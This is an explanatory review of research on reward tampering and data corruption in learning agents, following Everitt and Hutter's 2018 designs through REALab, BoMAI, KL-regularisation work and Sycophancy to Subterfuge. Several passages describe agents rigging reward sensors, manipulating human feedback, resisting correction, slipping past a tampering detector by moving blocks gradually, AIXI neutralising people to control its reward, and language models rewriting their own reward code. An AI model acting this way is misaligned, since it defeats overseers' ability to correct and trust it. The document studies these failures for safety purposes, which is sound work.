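The unaware agent has other weaknesses. It may never finish anything, like a person who keeps booking dentist appointments and cancelling them on the day because something else seems more urgent. It has no reason to find out more about what people want. It may also do things it could have known people would object to. If the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing but the predictor has not yet learned this, the agent will steal until someone notices and corrects it. An agent with a dynamic reward function would have taken the coming correction into account.

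### Using one set of beliefs

The integrated Bayesian agent keeps the dynamic reward function but has no separate predictor. It uses a single set of beliefs about both how the world works and which reward function is true.

Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.5 that its owner prefers paper clips to pencils, and paper clips are easier to make. It could ask a leading question that is certain to get the answer "paper clips". But the robot knows it would hear this answer whatever the owner prefers, so it learns nothing and the probability stays at 0.5. A Bayesian agent cannot expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction through its own plans. This is the basis for Theorem 27, which states that the agent has no direct incentive to corrupt data.

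The main drawback is that full Bayesian reasoning is usually computationally intractable. Engineers also find it convenient to build the predictor as a separate module. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs are right. If the agent learns from rewards alone, it may still come to prefer corrupted situations, for the reasons the shower robot illustrates.

### Testing for planted evidence

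A separate predictor may accept answers that the agent would discount. If it treats every answer as true, the suggestive question moves its belief in "paper clips" from 0.5 to 1. Everitt and Hutter's corruption test rejects any policy that the agent expects to change the predictor's belief on average. An honest question passes because, if the owner is equally likely to give either answer, the belief will move to 1 or 0 and the average will still be 0.5. The suggestive question fails because it raises the average to 1.

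The test grew out of *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, in which an agent uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. In one example, a chess agent believes that losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without a constraint, the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show a reward of 1. It treats this reward as proof that losing is good, so it values the plan at 1. With the constraint, the agent must value losing using its original beliefs, which gives −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

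Everitt and Hutter also tested the constraint in a toy world with 20 states. A reward maximiser always chose a state with rigged rewards. Under most settings, an agent under the constraint could choose only states with unrigged rewards. The 2016 theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it does not rule out accidental rigging.

A test of average belief can miss manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it a reward for that side winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that it will end up with the reward for a white win is 1/2, so the average belief does not change. The agent still makes the swap, because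 losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot shift the process's expected result. They call it "uninfluenceable" if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment, and they prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The chess example shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

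Theorem 28 is meant to justify the corruption test, but it assumes a stricter condition. It requires the average belief to stay the same for each possible sequence of actions and observations, taken separately. This rules out the chess trick, but it also rules out ordinary learning. Suppose the robot asks its honest question and then makes whatever the owner chose. In every history where it makes paper clips, the predictor's belief in "paper clips" is 1, so the policy violates the condition. The corruption test therefore lacks a proof, and the condition Theorem 28 assumes excludes robots that act on what people tell them.

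Another practical risk is that no policy will pass the test. If the agent can perfectly predict what the predictor will learn, even honest data changes the expected belief.

### Using data from a default policy

The counterfactual reward function evaluates a plan with the data that people would have supplied if the agent had followed some default policy. The agent cannot change that hypothetical data through its real actions, so it has no direct incentive to corrupt the real data (Theorem 29). The predictor doesn't have to be Bayesian, but the agent must be able to reason about what would have happened under another policy.

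*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives an example of the same idea. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to people who wear them. To sell more drinks, it gives everyone a wristband. The fix is to reward it for serving customers who would have had a wristband if it had checked everybody's ID. Handing out extra wristbands then no longer increases its reward, and the robot serves only people it believes are adults.

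This method depends on a good default policy. When an agent asks for information it needs, the answer counts only if the default policy would also have asked. The reader who posted notes gave the standard warning that if the default is to do nothing, the imagined data comes from programmers who are puzzled by their agent's silence and are trying to fix it. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that seeks knowledge or acts at random. The method also gives people no direct control, since their real-world decisions matter only as clues to what they would have decided in the imagined world.

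### The four blueprints

Everitt and Hutter combine these remedies into four designs. All four use simulation optimisation, action-observation grounding, a human who keeps supplying data, and decoupled data.

| Reward function | Aware of self-corruption? | Why false data brings no direct benefit | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | No | Plans ignore future data | Inconsistent plans, no protection of its goal, no wish to learn |
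| Dynamic, integrated Bayesian | Yes | The agent cannot expect to fool itself | Very heavy computation |
| Dynamic, with corruption test | Yes | The test rejects plans that shift the expected belief | Gap between test and proof, possibly no permitted plan |
| Counterfactual | Yes | Scores use data from a default policy | Extra simulation, dependence on the default policy |

Everitt and Hutter judged that each design has "seemingly manageable misalignment problems". Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, considered the integrated Bayesian agent the clear winner. He thought its only disadvantage was the amount of computation it needs, which he expected to be a bottleneck for all the designs. The comparison supports his ranking, since the integrated agent needs neither a test nor a default policy and doesn't keep abandoning its plans. But like the others, it depends on decoupled data, and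 Everitt and Hutter did not know how to guarantee that the data would be rich enough for it to learn correctly.

### How far the theorems reach

Theorems 26 to 29 compare only policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities. Real choices between honest and corrupt data rarely meet this condition. For example, a robot that asks an honest question can make pencils for an owner who wants pencils, while one that asks a suggestive question cannot tell what to make. The two robots act differently, so the theorems do not cover the choice between the two questions.

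Everitt and Hutter call the setup "somewhat contrived" for this reason. They expect the integrated Bayesian agent to generally prefer the more informative policy, which will often, but not always, be the honest one.

The theorems also do not remove indirect incentives. In Example 33, one action corrupts the data so that the predictor gives maximum reward for taking the same action again. An agent with a stationary reward function has no reason to plan this corruption. But if it takes the action once by accident, its updated reward function rewards repeating it, and the agent may continue for ever. Decoupled data can help if it keeps assigning a reward of 0 to the action and good rewards to the alternatives. However, Everitt and Hutter note that one can always define a more powerful action that overwrites enough of this data to cause the same repetition.

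The reader who posted notes was reluctant to call any of the four designs aligned, because an agent could learn a value function from people and pursue it faithfully, and the function could still be wrong. One of Everitt and Hutter's examples shows how this might happen even with uncorrupted data. If a designer saves computing power by giving the predictor too few parameters, no amount of data will let it learn what people want.

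## What became of the ideas, and do they apply to present-day AI?

Fourteen months after the June 2018 revision, Everitt and Hutter returned to many of the same remedies in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), with a narrower question and different mathematics. The journal *Synthese* published a revised version of this later paper in 2021.

The successor deals with reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that determines its reward, as when a robot rewrites its reward program. It sets aside reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing that process, as the CoastRunners boat did when it circled for points instead of racing. The 2018 report counted both as sources of misalignment. A designer who adopts every remedy in the successor still has to find a good reward function.

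### What the successor kept and renamed

The successor paper does not use Bayesian mixtures or define misalignment numerically. For most of the paper, the agent sees the full state of its world and knows how the world responds to its actions. Everitt and Hutter argue that this simplification barely affects their conclusions about incentives, except where the agent tampers with observations.

Most of the remedies still exist under new names. In the table, RF stands for reward function and TI for time-inconsistency, which arises when an agent's later actions follow a different reward function from its earlier ones.

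| 2018 report | Closest counterpart in 2019 | Closest counterpart in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation optimisation | Current-RF optimisation | Current-RF optimisation |
| Self-corruption aware | TI-aware | TI-considering |
| Self-corruption unaware | TI-unaware | TI-ignoring |
| Integrated Bayesian agent | Uninfluenceable reward modelling | Direct learning |
| Counterfactual reward function | Counterfactual reward modelling | Counterfactual RF |
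| Hibbard's model-based utility | Model-based rewards | Belief-based rewards |

The 2018 report lists the corruption test as one of four ways to remove the direct incentive to corrupt data. The 2019 version lists only three methods for learned reward functions, and none of them corresponds to the corruption test.

The two later versions also differ from each other. The 2019 version lists three types of tampering: with the reward function, with the human feedback that trains it, and with the observations it receives. The 2021 version lists two, because it counts misleading feedback as a way of tampering with the reward function. It also uses the term "instrumental goals", meaning things an agent would pursue because they help it get reward, where the 2019 version uses "incentives".

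The 2021 version is more cautious about Hibbard's proposal to reward an agent according to its beliefs about the world. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1). If further training leads it to store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may try to preserve its current predictive model. Belief-based rewards therefore work only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

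Another option in the 2021 version is a reward function that checks the agent's whole history. In one small grid, it could reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. This prevents the agent from getting reward with faked observations, but a designer who already knows the right steps could program them directly.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

The successor's main new tool is the causal influence diagram, a causal graph with extra kinds of node. Round nodes stand for events, square nodes for the agent's decisions, and diamond-shaped nodes for the quantities it tries to maximise. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

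One can look for tampering by following the arrows forward from a decision. If a path leads through the reward function to one of the agent's rewards, the agent may benefit from changing the reward function. If every path to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can only gain better information.

In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is

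reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

At the start, d is 1 and r is −1, which reflects what the user wants. The grid has one tile for each setting, and stepping on a tile switches its setting between 1 and −1.

An agent could leave one diamond in the goal area, or it could switch r to 1 and leave one diamond and one rock there. A standard agent expects a reward of 1 per step from the first plan and 2 from the second, so it tampers. A current-RF optimiser scores both outcomes with the original settings, which gives 1 for the first plan and 0 for the second, so it delivers only the diamond.

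In the standard agent's diagram, a path leads from its action through the later setting to the later reward. Current-RF optimisation removes this path. For a TI-aware agent, another path remains, because the setting affects its next action, which affects how many rocks end up in the goal area. Such agents protect their reward function because of this path, which is missing from the diagram of a TI-unaware agent's beliefs.

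Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no reason to prevent correction. A strongly corrigible agent also has reasons to keep the channel for corrections working and to avoid changes that its user may regret but cannot reverse. A TI-unaware agent can fail the stronger standard by starting an unstoppable diamond-making process even when it can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds.

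### Experiments with movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world built to test for tampering. An agent collects apples and receives its feedback through two blocks in the same world. The distance between the blocks along one axis encodes the feedback. Moving the base block corrupts the feedback permanently, while moving the other block corrupts it only briefly.

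Kumar and colleagues took inspiration for their formal model from the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards. A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), credits the broader idea of decoupling to Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis. Everitt co-wrote both the Kumar paper and its companion, and neither tests any of the four 2018 blueprints.

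In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, the corruption adds an average of 5 to answers about either action. Approval then averages 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so the agent still learns to favour working.

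The proof assumes that any corruption affects all questions equally. This assumption fails if an action raises approval only for itself, for example when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

Their main task offers small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a door. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback the agent observes ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10. They tried approval with two standard learning methods: policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, and Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is.

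| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

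Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that seeks approval one step at a time has no reason to detour to the blocks, although it will throw a block it happens to pass. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to that of an agent with secure rewards, which disturbs the blocks only by accident.

The detector is a practical example of why penalties fail. When Uesato and colleagues tried it on an agent that had not trained against it, it missed no tampering. But an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

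The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on secure rewards. A human supervisor would make mistakes and would also have to judge actions the agent never carried out.

### AIXI and power over reward

Hutter's research continued to focus on AIXI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* why AIXI would seek power. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If this is true, experience will probably make AIXI believe it. AIXI will then carry out any plan it can find to take control of its reward, including one that neutralises the people who might take control back. The argument assumes that such a plan is possible with the actions available to AIXI.

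Simulation optimisation would change what this agent maximises. Cohen and colleagues instead let it maximise reward but restrict the conditions it works under. Their agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so any power BoMAI gains outside the room comes too late to increase that episode's reward.

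Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent may behave badly even if the causal diagram of its situation looks safe, as it does here. The computer stores the rewards in its memory. BoMAI might form the hypothesis that the stored number is what matters, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process that later changes that number. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this hypothesis fits the agent's experience as well as the intended one does. Everitt and Hutter's diagrams have the same problem, because they usually rely on the agent having understood the general structure of its situation.

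To favour the intended hypothesis, BoMAI penalises hypotheses that need a lot of memory to simulate events during an episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually using only harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. The proof assumes that accurate but harmful hypotheses need more memory than the truth. As preliminary evidence for this assumption, they compare ten simulated environments and find that successful agents in larger environments tend to use wider neural networks. This evidence is weak because the comparison does not test whether modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory. The theorem also does not establish how long BoMAI takes to become safe.

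Other work complicates the 2018 argument that capable systems will converge on the Bayesian ideal. Meulemans and colleagues review results in which AIXI with a badly chosen prior never learns to act optimally, so two agents could match the ideal and still behave very differently. The original AIXI also cannot represent itself exactly, because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which jointly predicts its own actions and percepts, and obtain both positive and negative results.

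AIXI remains a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as the upper bound on a formal but uncomputable measure of intelligence.

### Do trained networks pursue reward?

The main objection to applying these ideas to current systems is that a trained network may not be trying to get reward. Alex Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to reward more likely, but the network does not have to represent reward or plan to obtain it. An agent that earned reward by delivering diamonds might come to want diamonds, or it might only acquire habits that tend to deliver them. Training also does not reinforce tampering if the agent never tampers during training.

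Everitt and Hutter partly anticipated the objection in their 2018 report, where they described ideal agents and warned that real networks update imperfectly. In 2019, they presented incentives as a guide to behaviour "in the limit of increasing capability", and accepted that training methods, data and chance also shape what an agent does. These caveats limit the theory's claims about current systems, but they do not show that more capable networks will become reward maximisers.

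Uesato and colleagues asked which function, if any, a learning algorithm optimises, and found that the feedback alone does not determine the answer. Two versions of their decoupled Q-learning agent received the same kind of feedback, but one lacked a correction for how often it asked about each action. That version tampered in 19% of episodes, compared with 12% for the other. Their proofs therefore analyse how training changes the policy and do not assume that the agent has a utility function.

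Their results also limit the objection's reach. The agent with ordinary rewards tampered in 78% of episodes. To learn this, it only had to disturb the blocks sometimes while exploring and have training reinforce the behaviour. A network can therefore learn to tamper whether or not it has reward as a goal. Turner's argument is strongest where training offers no opportunity to tamper. In that case, as with BoMAI's memory, the agent's experience does not determine whether it will pursue the task or the reward when the two require different actions.

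The analysis also depends on what counts as the agent. Everitt and Hutter note that when a system plans with a learned model of the world, its planner often finds policies that score well only because the model is wrong. The complete system has no reason to deceive itself, but its planner can still exploit the model's errors. Everitt and Hutter expect this to be less dangerous than tampering because it usually makes the system ineffective.

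Kumar and colleagues suggest more practical ways to judge the risk. Tampering is more likely when a single action can have large effects, when the task requires contact with the source of the feedback, and when the feedback is poorly isolated. In 2020 they thought that feedback was secure in many systems because the systems' actions could not reach it. A language model that runs commands on a computer is less restricted, especially if the program that grades its work runs on the same machine.

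### Evidence from language models

Language models are further from the 2018 setup than game-playing agents are. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that most of their training consists of predicting the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. For the reinforcement learning, developers often use a learned reward model, which resembles the report's reward predictor. Paul Christiano and colleagues had trained agents with learned reward models in 2017, before the report appeared, so the resemblance is not evidence that the report influenced this practice.

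A common safeguard is to keep the trained model close to a "base policy", the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the limits of this safeguard. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour gives that it is not following the base policy. Developers can cap the divergence, which is measured in units called nats. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can commit fully to behaviour that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations.

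Their theorem concerns a base policy that is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator assigns some probability to behaviour that those people would never choose, and it assigns relatively high probability to simple behaviour. Maximising reward is simple to describe, so an agent can wait for something unprecedented and then switch to maximising reward while diverging only slightly from the base policy. More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

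To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. The reward was a second program's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared these conversations with the base model's, it rated the base model's better 88.7% of the time.

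The silent teacher's behaviour counts as reward gaming because it left the scoring program and its inputs alone. Current-RF optimisation would not have helped, since the scoring program itself was at fault. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget leaves room for simple, undesirable behaviour. It does not test whether reward maximisation is simple enough for a real model to adopt.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a more pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns. When those hypotheses disagree, the agent may have to ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the trusted people. However, nobody knows how to build a practical version.

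Language models have also tampered in the stricter sense. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, then gave them access to code that appeared to compute their own reward. The models rewrote the code in well under 1% of trials. So tampering can emerge without direct training on it, but the rate is a poor guide to how often today's much more capable models would tamper.
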